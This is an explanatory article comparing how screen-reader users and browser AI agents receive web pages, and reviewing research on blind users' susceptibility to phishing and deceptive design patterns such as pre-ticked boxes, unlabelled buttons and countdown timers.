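# Deceptive web design as screen-reader users meet it, and what it predicts for AI agents

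## How screen readers and AI agents receive a web page

A deceptive pattern is an interface design that leads people into choices they would otherwise object to. Many researchers and regulators call it a dark pattern. Examples include a warranty that is already in the basket and a subscription that takes one click to start but a phone call to end. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission and international consumer-protection networks found at least one possible deceptive pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps they examined (cited in Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*).

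Much deceptive design works visually, through colour, size and position. Many blind and low-vision people read pages with a screen reader rather than by sight. A screen reader is software that speaks a page or sends it to a braille display, one element at a time. Users operate it by keyboard or touch gestures. A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and acts on them to carry out a user's task. Many agents also work from text, often the same text that a screen reader speaks.

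Research on blind users has produced three views about deceptive design: listening to a page exposes the deception, listening makes it worse, or the effect depends on the deceptive pattern. Whether any of these views applies to AI agents depends first on what screen readers and agents each receive from a page.

### Seven categories of deceptive pattern

Arunesh Mathur and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, crawled about 11,000 shopping websites and sorted the deceptive patterns they found into seven categories:

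- Sneaking: the site misrepresents what the user is doing, or hides or delays information the user would object to, such as a fee that first appears at the last step.
- Urgency: a deadline on a deal, such as a countdown timer, hurries the decision.
- Misdirection: visuals, wording or emotion steer the user towards one choice or away from another.
- Social proof: messages about what other customers do or think push the user to follow them.
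- Scarcity: a notice that stock is low or demand is high makes the product seem more desirable.
- Obstruction: the site makes something easy to get into and hard to get out of.
- Forced action: the user must do something unrelated, such as create an account, to finish the task.

Some of these consist almost entirely of words, such as "Only 2 left", which is the same claim in print, in speech and in a text file. Misdirection often also relies on visual emphasis, using colour, size or position to make one option stand out. When the emphasis misleads, researchers call it false hierarchy. Ersoy and colleagues use a later scheme with five categories. It keeps sneaking, obstruction and forced action, puts layout tricks under "interface interference", and groups most of the persuasive messages under "social engineering".

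### From page code to the accessibility tree

A web page reaches the browser as HTML, a text file in which tags mark elements such as headings, paragraphs, links and buttons. The browser parses the file into a tree of objects, the Document Object Model (DOM), with one node for each element. Scripts on the page may then add, remove or change nodes, and on a modern shopping site they do so constantly. Style sheets control each element's position, size, colour and visibility.

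The browser uses the DOM and the styles to build the accessibility tree, a smaller structure that lists the page's elements with their roles, names and states. The tree omits most boxes that exist only for spacing, along with elements that the style sheet hides completely or that the developer has marked with the attribute `aria-hidden="true"`. The attribute is useful for keeping decoration out of the tree, but it also means that something can be clearly visible on the screen and absent from the tree. Developers can also move text off the visible screen and leave it in the tree, usually to help screen-reader users.

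Each control in the tree has a role, a state and a label. The role is the kind of control, such as button, link, checkbox or heading. The state is its condition, such as checked or expanded. The label, which specialists call the accessible name, is the text that identifies the control. To compute it, the browser looks first for a pointer to other text on the page, then for a name that the developer wrote into the code by hand. It then tries the ordinary sources, such as the caption tied to a form field, the words inside a button or the alternative text of an image, and finally a tooltip. If all of these are empty, the control enters the tree with a role and no label.

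Developers can write an element's name by hand using ARIA, a set of code attributes for specifying roles, labels and states. An ARIA label replaces a button's visible text in the accessibility tree, and the browser does not check that the two match. A button that shows "Continue" can have the label "Start free trial", or the other way round.

Missing labels are common. In 2026 the accessibility organisation WebAIM ran an automated checker on the home pages of the top million websites and found an average of 56.1 errors per page, up from 51 the year before. In 2025, 48.2% of home pages had form fields without labels and 29.6% had empty buttons (WebAIM, 2025). Shopping sites averaged 71.2 errors, the most of any category. These counts are minimums, because an automated checker catches only some kinds of fault.

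### From the tree to speech

A screen reader gets the accessibility information that the browser has passed to the operating system, rather than reading the image on the screen. For *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility*, a study of consent pop-ups, Clarke and Mehrnezhad (2026) ran a real, visible browser window for every site because NVDA, a free screen reader for Windows, takes its information from the system's accessibility interfaces. NVDA keeps a text copy of the page, called a "virtual buffer", which the user moves through with the keyboard.

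At each element, the screen reader speaks the label, role and state, as in "Email me offers, check box, not checked". The wording and order vary between products and settings. Colour, size and position normally go unspoken. On a phone, users can swipe from element to element, or slide a finger across the screen and hear the element under it, which tells them some of the layout.

Reading order, the order in which elements reach the listener, generally follows the code rather than the layout on screen. A style sheet can move the last element in the file to the top of the display, but a listener who starts from the beginning will still hear it last. Kanchi, So and Gajos (2026), in *CORAL*, describe how a sighted user can take in several regions and their grouping at once, while a screen-reader user receives elements one at a time and has to work out the layout from them.

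Keyboard focus marks the element that will receive the next key press. The Tab key moves focus from one control to the next, skipping ordinary text, so someone who tabs through a form hears the fields and buttons but may miss a sentence about price between them. Scripts can also move focus. A well-built pop-up moves focus inside itself when it opens and keeps it there until the user closes it. If a pop-up leaves focus where it was, the listener gets no sign that it has opened. The eleven blind and low-vision people whom Kanchi and colleagues interviewed reported that they could miss changes a page made on its own until they explored the page again. A listener also cannot always tell whether information is absent or just out of reach.

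Few people listen to a long page from top to bottom. Screen readers on a computer offer single-key shortcuts that jump to the next heading, link, button or form field, and can also list all the headings or links on a page. WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026) has 1,780 valid responses, and it asked what people do first to find something on a lengthy page:

| First step on a lengthy page | Share of respondents |
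|---|---|
| Move through the headings | 67.8% |
| Use the Find feature | 12.5% |
| Read through the page | 9.7% |
| Move through the links | 6.7% |
| Move through marked regions such as "main" or "search" | 3.4% |

Among the survey's self-described advanced users, 72.1% start with headings, compared with 41.4% of beginners. The respondents were volunteers and 57.8% of them called themselves advanced, so the survey probably overstates how practised the typical user is. Navigating by headings is also impossible on pages that have none, which made up 9.8% of home pages in WebAIM's 2025 scan. Jumping between headings can take a listener past a deceptive sales message, but it can also take them past the line that discloses a charge.

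Clarke and Mehrnezhad cite figures showing that over two million people in the United Kingdom live with sight loss and that around 19% of them use a screen reader, which works out to roughly 380,000 people.

### Screen magnification

Some of the studies of deceptive design also include people who use screen magnification, which works quite differently from a screen reader. A magnifier enlarges part of the rendered image, so it preserves colour, relative size and visual emphasis, although many users also change the colours or raise the contrast. But the user sees less of the page at once. At four times magnification, the display shows one sixteenth of the original area, and the user has to pan to see the rest. A bright button may fill the view while the refusal link sits just outside it.

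The American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) surveyed 398 people about the tools they use. Separately installed screen-reading software was used by 67.8%, magnification software by 12.8%, and a product that combines the two by 4.0%. People could name more than one tool, so the groups overlap. A study that reports on "blind and low-vision participants" together may therefore combine results from people who never receive a page's colours and people who see the page enlarged, colours included.

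### What browser agents receive

Browser agents work in a loop that Ersoy and colleagues call observe, plan and act. The agent's software collects a description of the current page and sends it to a language model in a prompt that also contains the user's goal. The model returns the next action, such as clicking or typing. The software carries out the action in the browser, and the loop starts again with the changed page.

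An agent's input format is the form in which it receives a description of a web page. *Build agent-friendly websites*, on Google's developer site web.dev, lists three sources: screenshots, raw HTML and the accessibility tree. The model receives both HTML and the tree as text, so an agent may get text, a picture, or both. Raw HTML contains more than the tree, including style names like "btn-primary" that hint at how an element looks.

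Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the documentation for connecting Claude models to a browser, describes two ways for the model to receive a page. One command returns the accessibility tree as lines of text. A search button, for example, appears as `button "Search" [ref_4]`, and the model can click it by giving the reference number. A second command returns a screenshot, which lets the model click by pixel coordinates. Anthropic advises developers to prefer the tree where a page has a usable one, partly because reading it often costs less than processing an image. It recommends screenshots when layout or images matter, or when the tree does not describe the content, as with an interface drawn on a canvas.

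The tree command's settings affect how much of the page the model receives. By default, the command returns every visible element. The "interactive" filter returns only the controls and leaves out ordinary text, which is close to what a screen-reader user gets from the Tab key. Unlike someone listening to a screen reader, the model receives the whole list in a single message, up to a recommended cap of 50,000 characters, so it does not have to wait through earlier items to reach later ones.

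OpenAI's approach relies heavily on screenshots. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends that the model write short programs that operate the browser and send back screenshots along with any text the programs print. Playwright, one of the libraries it suggests for this, can also query a page's code, so an agent built this way need not depend on images alone. With the alternative, a "computer tool", the model receives a screenshot and returns an instruction such as a left click at x 405, y 157. Google describes much the same loop for its Gemini models, which analyse the user's request and a screenshot, then propose an action.

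*Playwright MCP* is at the other end. It is a connector that lets a language model control a browser through accessibility snapshots, without needing a vision model. An agent that uses it in this way is the closest equivalent to a screen-reader user in terms of the input it receives.

These arrangements change quickly. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, interpreted page structure with the same ARIA labels and roles that support screen readers, according to OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* help page. In July 2026, Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* that the company was withdrawing Atlas. OpenAI planned to spread some of its agent features across the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026). Websites can also offer the desktop app's agent ready-made functions,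 such as one for updating a shopping cart, through a proposed standard called WebMCP, according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*. The site's owner writes this separate interface for the agent, and screen readers have no close counterpart to it.

Faults in the accessibility tree affect the agents that read it. Google's *Accessibility for agents* warns developers that missing labels can stop both agents and people with visual disabilities from completing a task.

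### One checkout page, four ways

Suppose a shop sells headphones for £40. Its checkout page includes a protection plan that the shop has already ticked, and a panel offering free delivery opens over the middle of the page. Ersoy and colleagues use a similar case to introduce their work, a free-trial pop-up with a prominent blue button and a small "x". In simplified form, the code might be:

```html
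<h1>Checkout</h1>
<p>Headphones, £40.00</p>
<label><input type="checkbox" checked>
  Two-year protection plan, £6.99</label>
<button>Pay now</button>

<div class="panel">
  <h2>Free delivery for 30 days</h2>
  <p>Then £7.99 a month until you cancel.</p>
  <button class="bright">Accept offer</button>
  <a class="faint" href="/pay">No thanks</a>
  <button class="corner"><svg>...</svg></button>
</div>
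```

The last button, which closes the panel, contains a drawing of a cross but no text, so its label is empty. The four readers receive the four controls at issue as follows, with the text agent's lines written in the style of Anthropic's tool.

| Control | Sighted person | Screen reader | Text-reading agent | Screenshot-reading agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Large green button in the centre | "Accept offer, button" | `button "Accept offer" [ref_3]` | Image of a large green button with those words |
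| Refuse | Small pale grey words | "No thanks, link" | `link "No thanks" [ref_4]` | Image of small pale grey words |
| Protection plan | Small ticked box, dimmed behind the panel | "Two-year protection plan, £6.99, check box, checked" | `checkbox "Two-year protection plan, £6.99" checked [ref_1]` | Image of a small, dimmed ticked box |
| Close | Small cross in the corner | "Button" | `button "" [ref_5]` | Image of a small cross in the corner |

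The sighted shopper first sees the panel, then the green button within it. "No thanks" is easy to miss. If the designer set it in light grey (#BBBBBB) on white, its contrast ratio is about 1.9 to 1. Accessibility guidelines ask for at least 4.5 to 1 for standard text, according to HTTP Archive, a project that tracks web technology. The ticked plan sits in the dimmed background, where a shopper busy with the panel may not look.

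A screen reader drops the buttons' visual emphasis and reads "Accept offer" and "No thanks" one after the other in the same voice. It does announce the tick, provided the user reaches that control. Much then depends on the order in which the content is read. Because the panel comes last in the code, a user who reads from the top hears the headphones, the plan and "Pay now" before anything about delivery, and may well pay without learning that the panel exists. If a script moves focus to the panel's first control when it opens, the user first hears "Accept offer, button", and the jump skips the earlier sentence about £7.99 a month. A developer can prevent this by marking the panel as a dialog and linking that sentence to it as a description, which many screen readers speak on entry, but the code above does neither.

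The text-reading agent also gets both choices on equal terms, one line each. If it asked for every visible element, it also gets the £7.99 monthly charge. With the "interactive" filter, it gets five controls, none of which mentions that charge. The agent also may not see the word "checked", because in Anthropic's arrangement the developer's own software produces the text of the tree, and the published examples contain no checkbox. If the developer left out such states, the agent would receive the plan's name and price without learning that the shop had already selected it.

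In principle, an agent that works from screenshots receives the same view as a sighted shopper. The green button is large, the refusal is faint, and the agent can recognise the cross, which a text agent receives only as an empty label. However, the screenshot agent misses anything covered by the panel or below the edge of the window until it closes the panel or scrolls. An agent with both formats could use each to fill gaps in the other. Although screenshots convey the page's visual emphasis, only experiments on agents can show how much it influences their choices.

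In Mathur and colleagues' taxonomy, the contrast between the two choices is misdirection and the ticked plan is sneaking. The problem with the close button doesn't fit neatly into any of the seven categories. A developer may have caused it by forgetting one attribute, without trying to sell anything, but a screen-reader user still has one fewer way out than someone who can see the cross.

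## The view that reading without sight exposes scams

Phishing is posing as a trusted party in a message or on a website to obtain credentials, money or information. A typical phishing email has a bank's logo and colours, a warning about a problem with the account and a request to follow a link. Most recipients can see, so scammers put much of their effort into making the email look right. Some researchers have concluded that screen-reader users are harder to fool.

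Blythe, Petrie and Clark (2011) set out the reasoning in *F for Fake*. A copied logo can reassure someone who sees it, but a listener hears only that the email contains a graphic. Tricks that rely on the shapes of letters also fail. A scammer might register "L1oyds", with the digit 1 as its second character, because it looks like "Lloyds", but the digit sounds nothing like an L when spoken. Some misspellings are also easier to notice, because a sighted person skimming an email can miss them, while a speech synthesiser pronounces the letters it receives and may garble the word. The listener also can't see a polished layout that would make the message more credible, so the story has to convince them through its words.

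### Eight interviews and a survey

Blythe and colleagues initially suspected that blind people might be more vulnerable to phishing, because many security warnings in browsers and toolbars were visual. They interviewed eight blind members of the British Computer Association of the Blind about how they handled email, then asked them to read ten phishing emails and point out anything suspicious. The emails came from MillerSmiles, an online archive of reported scams.

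None of the eight participants fell for any of the emails. They often identified a scam within the first few lines, from an impersonal greeting, a grammatical mistake or an unlikely story, and some laughed when they recognised an old one. They caught misspellings immediately, even when the speech was very fast. One remarked, "I've never thought of my screen reader as a security device before", and decided that in a way it was. They also routinely deleted anything remotely suspicious, and several said that being blind meant having to be cautious.

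The test was easy in that the participants knew they were looking for suspicious features and all ten emails were scams, so a person who distrusted everything would also have scored ten out of ten. An inbox contains genuine messages too, and such a person would wrongly delete them. The researchers acknowledged that the eight participants were also highly computer literate.

The same paper includes an online survey that came closer to a fair test, because it covered genuine emails and sighted people. Its 224 respondents judged ten phishing emails and ten genuine advertisements or charity appeals, first from the subject line alone and then with the full text. Thirty-two of them were blind or partially sighted. The researchers used two measures:

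- Accuracy is the share of all the emails that a person classified correctly.
- Precision is the share of the emails a person called phishing that really were phishing.

Someone who called every email phishing would catch all the scams but score only 50% on each measure. Based on the interviews, the researchers predicted that blind respondents would do better than sighted ones on both measures. They found no significant difference on either, whether they accepted only "definitely" as a correct answer or also accepted "probably".

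One group had only 32 people and the other had 192, which is too few in the smaller group to show that the two were equal. With groups of these sizes, a standard test has about a 74% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and it would often miss a smaller one. But a large advantage for the blind and partially sighted group would probably have shown up.

The survey results also raise a problem for the claim about logos. Respondents caught significantly fewer of the five phishing emails with logos than of the five without. If the logos caused this, people who could not see them should have been unaffected, but the researchers found no difference between blind and sighted respondents in their reactions to logos. Some partially sighted respondents may have seen the logos, which would blur the comparison. The emails with logos may also have been harder to catch mainly because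 their text was more convincing, since the two sets contained different emails rather than the same emails with and without logos.

The paper's abstract and conclusion describe the interviews but leave out the comparison between blind and sighted respondents. The paper has 84 Scopus citations, according to its university record, and at least two later papers generalized from the interviews. Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a review of 45 papers on why people fall for phishing, wrote that blind people are "significantly better" at identifying phishing emails than other users, citing only Blythe and colleagues. They attributed the supposed advantage to most attackers not designing their emails with blind users in mind. Their review covered only papers with more than 20 participants. The eight interviews alone would not have met that threshold. The survey did, but it found no difference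 between blind and sighted respondents.

*Design and Evaluation of Inclusive Email Security Indicators* (Yu, Ashok and colleagues, 2023) also summarised the interviews as showing that people with visual impairments are better at identifying phishing emails. But all eight interviewees were blind, so the interviews could not show whether they were better than anyone else.

### Four phishing emails in a Pakistani inbox

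*Investigating Phishing Threats in the Email Browsing Experience of Visually Impaired Individuals* (Khan, Atique and Javed, 2024) reports a harder test. The researchers recruited 11 screen-reader users in Pakistan and told them the study was about the accessibility of email services. Each participant played a manager at a Lahore electricity company who has returned from a week's leave and has half an hour to deal with his inbox. The inbox held six ordinary emails and four phishing emails. Participants used their own computers with their usual screen-reader settings. The researchers excluded one participant who also used magnification, leaving ten for the analysis.

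| Phishing email | Some of the warning signs | Caught by |
|---|---|---|
| The boss wants an invoice paid immediately and discreetly | Sender's address made of random letters and digits; text entirely in capitals | 0 of 10 |
| Outlook reports unusual activity and asks the user to log in | Sender "doonaughtreply"; "u" and "ur" for "you" and "your"; a link containing "mikerosoft" | 7 of 10 |
| The tax authority reports a discrepancy and attaches a file | Sender "Fedral Bord of Revenew"; blurred logo; coloured text | 3 of 10 |
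| A telecoms company's support team sends a file to download | Gmail address; odd font and layout; outdated logo | 3 of 10 |

The last two counts are an inference from the chi-square statistic that Khan and colleagues published, 11.282. The statistic measures how unevenly the catches fell across the four emails. If three people caught each of those two emails, the average is 3.25 catches per email and the overall catch rate is 0.325, which gives:

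χ² = [(0 − 3.25)² + (7 − 3.25)² + (3 − 3.25)² + (3 − 3.25)²] ÷ (10 × 0.325 × 0.675) ≈ 11.28

No other pair of counts produces the published figure. The paper reports the statistic with two degrees of freedom, but four emails, each either caught or missed, give three. The chance of a result at least this uneven is about 0.01 with three, as the researchers reported, but would be about 0.004 with two, so the "2" is probably a misprint. A bigger weakness is that the test treats the 40 judgements as independent, although they came from only ten people.

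Participants caught 13 of the 40 phishing emails. Eight of the ten participants caught at least one, but only one person caught three, and nobody caught all four. In interviews afterwards, nine said they were very cautious about phishing. One of the two who caught none claimed they had never been a victim because they were "extremely careful".

The results depended heavily on the story in the email. All ten participants agreed to make the payment for the supposed boss, a case of spearphishing, which is a scam tailored to a particular person. One participant explained, "I can't make the boss angry", a pressure that would also work on a sighted employee. The fake Outlook warning was a common type of scam, and one participant recognised it because they had received similar emails before. Familiarity with the story, rather than anything specific to listening, may explain why seven participants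 caught it.

### Misspellings that sound right

Sound-alike phishing uses words or addresses that are spelt wrongly but sound like the real thing. Khan and colleagues put several examples in their emails. Participants who relied on the speech alone did not notice that "doonaught" stood for "do not" or that "Fedral Bord of Revenew" was misspelt. Only one participant noticed "u" and "ur", by having the screen reader spell out the email character by character. That participant said doing this would take too long for everyday email.

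Blythe and colleagues observed misspellings that sounded garbled, while those in Pakistan could not be heard. These findings are compatible because a speech synthesiser works out how to pronounce an unfamiliar word from its spelling, so a listener can hear a misspelling only if it changes the pronunciation. "Acocunt" for "account" produces an odd sound, but "Revenew" follows ordinary English spelling patterns and sounds just like "revenue". A listener is therefore likely to miss "Revenew", which a sighted reader can spot at a glance, but to notice the 1 in "L1oyds", which a sighted reader may well miss.

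Web addresses are especially vulnerable to this trick because a single extra letter leads to a different site. For *Security Implications of Online Accessibility Obstacles for Users with Visual Impairments* (2019), Napoli, Baig and colleagues copied the website of CNIB, a Canadian charity for blind people, from cnib.ca to ccnib.ca, a domain they had bought. They asked six people with visual impairments, all familiar with the real site, to check that the site was legitimate and then donate $10 with a card the researchers supplied. None identified it as fake. The screen reader JAWS pronounced both addresses "cuh-nib dot cah". Participants could have found the extra "c" by going through the address one letter at a time, but none did.

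In *Broken Access*, Akanda, Mahdad and Saxena (2025) tested the same weakness with software instead of blind participants. They recorded screen readers speaking pairs of addresses such as "bankofamerica" and "bankoffamerica", or "wellsfargo" and "wellssfargo". Speech-recognition software then transcribed the recordings, and a second program scored how closely the transcripts matched. The score was 100%, meaning that the transcripts contained the same words. Speech-recognition software tends to turn unclear sounds into familiar words, so a person might still hear a difference that it missed. But the "cuh-nib" example shows that a screen reader can pronounce two addresses identically, in which case careful listening won't help.

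Fast speech may make the problem worse. One participant in Pakistan said that screen readers usually run so fast that misspellings are hard to make out. Others had the same trouble with capital letters. NVDA can mark capitals with a change of tone, but people could not pick out the change at their usual speeds, and nobody realised that the boss's email was entirely in capitals.

Akanda and colleagues also measured the effect of speed by using speech-recognition software to transcribe the iPhone's VoiceOver screen reader as it read the login steps for an authentication app. At VoiceOver's default speed of 50%, the transcript matched the original text by 37.32%. The match fell to 18.06% at a speed of 60%, to 1.85% at 70%, and to zero at 80% and above. Practised listeners may cope with fast speech much better than the software did. The eight people whom Blythe and colleagues interviewed caught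 misspellings at high speed. Speed probably matters less when a mistake produces a strange word than when it only slightly changes the sound.

### What listeners skip

An email program usually shows the sender's name and address together, and a scammer can use any name. In the Pakistani study, only 40% of participants heard a sender's address even once. The rest relied on the name and used shortcuts to jump to the body of the message. All ten participants did this with the email sent in the boss's name, so none of them heard its address, an obviously random string beginning "u3u98939209p" that would have been suspicious in any format.

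Yu and colleagues found similar habits at the University of Illinois. In their exploratory study, 21 people with visual impairments acted as a manager's assistant and went through a Gmail inbox containing one genuine and two phishing emails. Participants had trouble identifying certain phishing emails and rarely noticed Gmail's security warnings. Across the whole project, most participants used shortcut keys to skip the top part of an email. Screen-reader users also often listened to a whole message from the inbox list without opening it.

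Ashok, who shared first authorship of that paper, had earlier studied how screen-reader users deal with phishing emails and websites. *An analysis of screen reader users' susceptibility to phishing* (Ashok, 2021) found that they checked a page's address only when something on the page had already made them suspicious, which a convincing copy of a website would not do. They also did not notice when visual elements were missing from a page, so a fake without the usual images could go undetected.

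*A big phish is (not) in sight* (Janeiro, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Lisbon, helps explain how a screen reader can be both useful and risky. Janeiro interviewed ten screen-reader users, analysed 59 forum posts and ran 14 laboratory sessions. In the inbox list, participants listened to the sender, subject and preview, and discarded emails from unlikely sources or with unexpected requests. Once they had opened an email, they often ignored the sender and went straight to the content. If it sounded legitimate, they accepted it without inspecting it in detail.

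This two-stage pattern fits the results from Pakistan. Listeners recognize a familiar scam from its opening words. A message that claims to be from the boss passes the first stage because the listener knows the apparent sender, and by the second stage the listener is no longer checking who sent it.

Sighted people also skip information that could expose a scam. Zhuo and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study in which ordinary users spent most of their time on the body of an email, while experts paid more attention to the header and attachments. In *Why Phishing Works*, a 2006 study of phishing websites, 23% of participants never looked at the address bar or the browser's other security indicators. But the address stays on screen, where a sighted person may notice it by chance. A screen-reader user needs extra time and keystrokes to hear it, and more still to have it spelt out.

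Many scams are built for the eye, but many of the clues that expose them are also visual, and people who read without sight can miss them. The disability organisation Vision Australia (2025) warns that messy layouts, suspicious logos and strange formatting are harder to catch when listening line by line. Kaspersky's *How people with visual impairments can stay safe from cyberthreats* describes a case in which scammers took over a journalist's social media account and advertised cheap laptops. The page carried a notice that it was "temporarily restricted", and the account's biography and list of followed accounts had changed. A blind student named Tim heard none of these signs from his screen reader, and he sent the scammers money.

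### Why the results differ

What participants were told could account for a good part of the gap between eight perfect records in Britain and a one-third catch rate in Pakistan. Blythe and colleagues asked their interviewees to look for suspicious features, while Khan and colleagues disguised the purpose of their study, so their participants were concentrating on clearing an inbox. Zhuo and colleagues describe an experiment by Parsons and colleagues in which people who knew the study was about phishing performed significantly better than people who did not.

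The emails also differed greatly. The British interviewees read real scams from an archive, which scammers had presumably written with sighted people in mind. In a sample of 100 emails from the same archive in October 2009, 82% posed as banks or building societies and 64% carried a logo. Khan and colleagues wrote their own emails and included cues that they expected blind people to find difficult. Listeners therefore had a good chance of doing well on the archive emails and were likely to do badly on the ones Khan and colleagues wrote. Neither set is a representative sample of the emails blind people receive.

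Misspellings were an unreliable clue even in the archive. Only 11% of the 100 emails had three or more obvious spelling mistakes, half had one or two, and 38% had none. Scammers can now ask a language model to correct their text, which removes this clue for listeners and sighted readers alike.

The participants also differed. The British sample came from an association of computer users, and its members described strict security routines. Participants in Pakistan used Gmail or Outlook regularly and had occupations including teaching and music. Ten of the 11 recruits were men, and five were between 18 and 25. Khan and colleagues suggested that language, local scams and digital literacy could all affect the results, but their study cannot separate these effects from that of using a screen reader.

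With samples this small, chance could also have exaggerated the contrast. If eight out of eight people avoid being fooled, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate still extends down to about 63%. If none of ten people catch the email from the boss, the interval extends up to about 31%. The evidence from Pakistan shows that screen-reader users can miss serious scams, but not precisely how often they do.

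None of this shows whether blind people do worse than sighted people, because the researchers in Pakistan, Canada and Illinois tested no matched sighted group. The fake charity website fooled all six of its visitors, but it could easily have fooled six sighted visitors too. In *Why Phishing Works*, good phishing websites fooled 90% of participants. If each of six visitors had the same 10% chance of spotting the fake, the chance that all of them would miss it was 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

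Of these studies, only the survey by Blythe and colleagues compared blind and sighted people directly, and it found no significant difference. A better comparison would match the two groups by their experience with computers, hide the study's purpose, and give both the same mixture of genuine and phishing emails. Some scams would contain errors that are easy to hear but hard to see, such as "L1oyds", and others the reverse, such as "Revenew". Screen-reader users would probably do better on the first kind and worse on the second, so their overall score would depend on how many of each the researchers included.

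## The view that screen readers make deceptive design worse

Most deceptive patterns are on genuine websites. A listener who catches one false detail in a phishing email can discard the whole message, but someone who wants to buy from a real shop still has to work out which controls do what they want. Lewis, Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Inaccessible and Deceptive*, interviewed people who mostly do this by ear and found that missing labels, poor reading order and similar barriers made deceptive patterns harder to notice and escape. Some barriers misled people on their own.

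### Sixteen interviews and 24 diary entries

Fifteen of the 16 participants mainly used screen readers, and the other mainly used voice assistants. Their experience with these tools ranged from one year to more than 35. Most were blind, a few had low vision, and one had a chronic illness and used a screen reader to avoid motion sickness.

In interviews of about an hour, Lewis explained deceptive patterns, then asked participants about their experiences of each of Mathur and colleagues' seven categories in turn. Eleven participants then kept a diary for two weeks. They submitted 24 entries recording the site, what they were trying to do, what got in the way and how they dealt with it. Lewis also visited the sites participants had named to check their descriptions, although some of the sites had changed by then.

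Participants described accessibility problems with five of the seven categories: sneaking, forced action, misdirection, obstruction and urgency. They also described a sixth pattern that Lewis had not introduced, which researchers call nagging, meaning repeated interruptions unrelated to the user's task.

None of the 16 people described accessibility-related trouble with scarcity or social proof, even though Lewis had asked about both. This makes sense if the extra harm comes from differences between what is on the screen and what the listener hears, because a message like "Only 2 left" is the same either way. Such a message may still push a blind shopper into buying. With so small a sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar users who have such trouble runs from zero to about 21%.

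### How each pattern worked

All the participants had come across controls that a screen reader announced only as "button" or "unlabeled button", or did not announce at all. When the control was a checkbox that the site had already ticked, the missing label could lead to sneaking, and several people had signed up for promotions this way without knowing it. In the headphones checkout, the listener heard the name and price of the protection plan along with the word "checked". Without the label, they would have known that they had agreed to something but not what it was. One participant, describing a physical therapy service, could not always tell whether a box was ticked or whether they had managed to untick it. A screen reader can therefore reveal a pre-ticked box only if the developer has coded the box properly.

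In one example of misdirection, a dental website labelled both its "submit" and "cancel" buttons "submit". A sighted patient could presumably tell them apart at a glance, but the participant who reported the problem still occasionally pressed the wrong one. In another example, a participant who had some sight and used both a magnifier and a screen reader was trying to message an Uber driver. The app had moved the cancel button and given it the same colour and shape as the message button, and the screen reader announced it only as "button". The participant cancelled the ride by mistake and had to pay a fee.

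The same participant described a more familiar kind of misdirection, a red sign-up button with "No thanks" below it in light blue on white. This design relies on visual emphasis, so a screen reader removes the problem. Lewis and colleagues also count the participant's earlier example as misdirection, but in that case the screen reader causes the problem.

The examples of forced action were mostly CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to tell people from bots. Participants described reCAPTCHA v2, which can ask users to identify pictures or read distorted text. It has an audio version, but the speech is often muffled and noisy. One participant said that the noise was there to discourage bots, "which also discourages me". This is the weakest of the six as a case of deception, because participants understood why sites need security and the test does not mislead anyone about what it requires,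 though it does stop people from finishing what they came to do.

Obstruction often made it hard to close an ad or cancel a subscription. Five participants said that the buttons for dismissing ads often had no label. When one of them couldn't find a close button, they would press a keyboard shortcut to close what they thought was a tab, but this would close the entire website. Another would pass an unlabelled ad, go back through the page and find that its close button now had a label.

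One diary entry described a Home Depot email with its unsubscribe link at the very bottom, among the last links the Tab key would reach. The participant was using magnification at the time and inferred that a screen-reader user would have more trouble reaching the link. A screen-reader user who knows how to open a list of links could jump straight to "unsubscribe", unless the link has no clear label, a problem another participant found in a different subscription email.

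Countdown timers, which sites use to create urgency, could keep interrupting participants. A sighted buyer can look away from a timer, but some screen readers announced the remaining time again and again. On the ticket site Ticketmaster, one participant had to type in a credit card number while listening to the countdown. Another sometimes switched to a braille display to get away from the speech, but if the countdown appeared there too, the only option left was sighted help. Developers can control these announcements with an ARIA setting that determines whether a screen reader speaks changes to part of a page. If they turn the announcements off completely, the buyer may not know about the deadline. Some participants thought a timer could be useful if it announced the time at intervals.

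Nagging mostly meant pop-up ads. On a website for learning music, an ad appeared every time one participant finished a song. They found it so hard to dismiss that they would refresh the page and start the song over. Other ads moved the screen reader's focus away from the text, and closing an ad could leave the listener in a different part of the page. Sighted readers find these ads annoying too, but they can usually see where they left off.

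Some of the worst cases combined several patterns. The only way one participant could find to close an ad on the website of CVS, an American pharmacy chain, was to press a button that opened a page of snack offers. Another participant, reading the news site 1440, kept getting an ad for a learning service that was supposedly free but, according to their diary, "really NOT FREE". They eventually subscribed just to get rid of the ad.

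### Guessing, paying for help and giving up

Participants often had to guess what a control did. One reasoned that if a page had no submit button but did have a "graphic 32 button", that was probably the submit button. If the field after "username" had no label, it was probably for the password. These guesses rely on websites following conventions, so they work fairly well when a developer has forgotten a label. A deceptive page may break the same conventions on purpose, for example by putting "accept" where people expect "close". The habits that help people use badly built pages could therefore make them easier to trick, although Lewis and colleagues did not test this.

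Seven participants sometimes used services such as Aira, in which a sighted person helps remotely with visual tasks. Aira charges a monthly fee for a limited number of minutes. One participant had 30 minutes a month and had to be careful about when to use them. Mistakes can cost the most on payment pages, which are also where people least want a stranger to see the screen. One participant said they would probably abandon a purchase on an inaccessible payment page rather than share card details, even with a service they trusted.

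Others relied on family or volunteers. One sent pictures of CAPTCHAs to their mother or sister, and once had to hand the phone to their husband so he could close an ad in Wordle. The technical solutions took skill. One participant lined up two cursors in the screen reader JAWS and simulated a mouse click to untick a box. Another switched between screen readers. Three tried ad blockers but gave up because the blockers also removed content they wanted or made some tasks harder.

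When nothing worked, people left the site, which is usually the opposite of what the designer wanted. One participant was less likely to use a site that had countdown timers. The participant with motion sensitivity said a spinning carousel of ads made them want to look at the ads less. Lewis and colleagues describe this as deceptive design "backfiring". A user who leaves has in one sense escaped the manipulation, but may also have gone without the article or plane ticket they came for.

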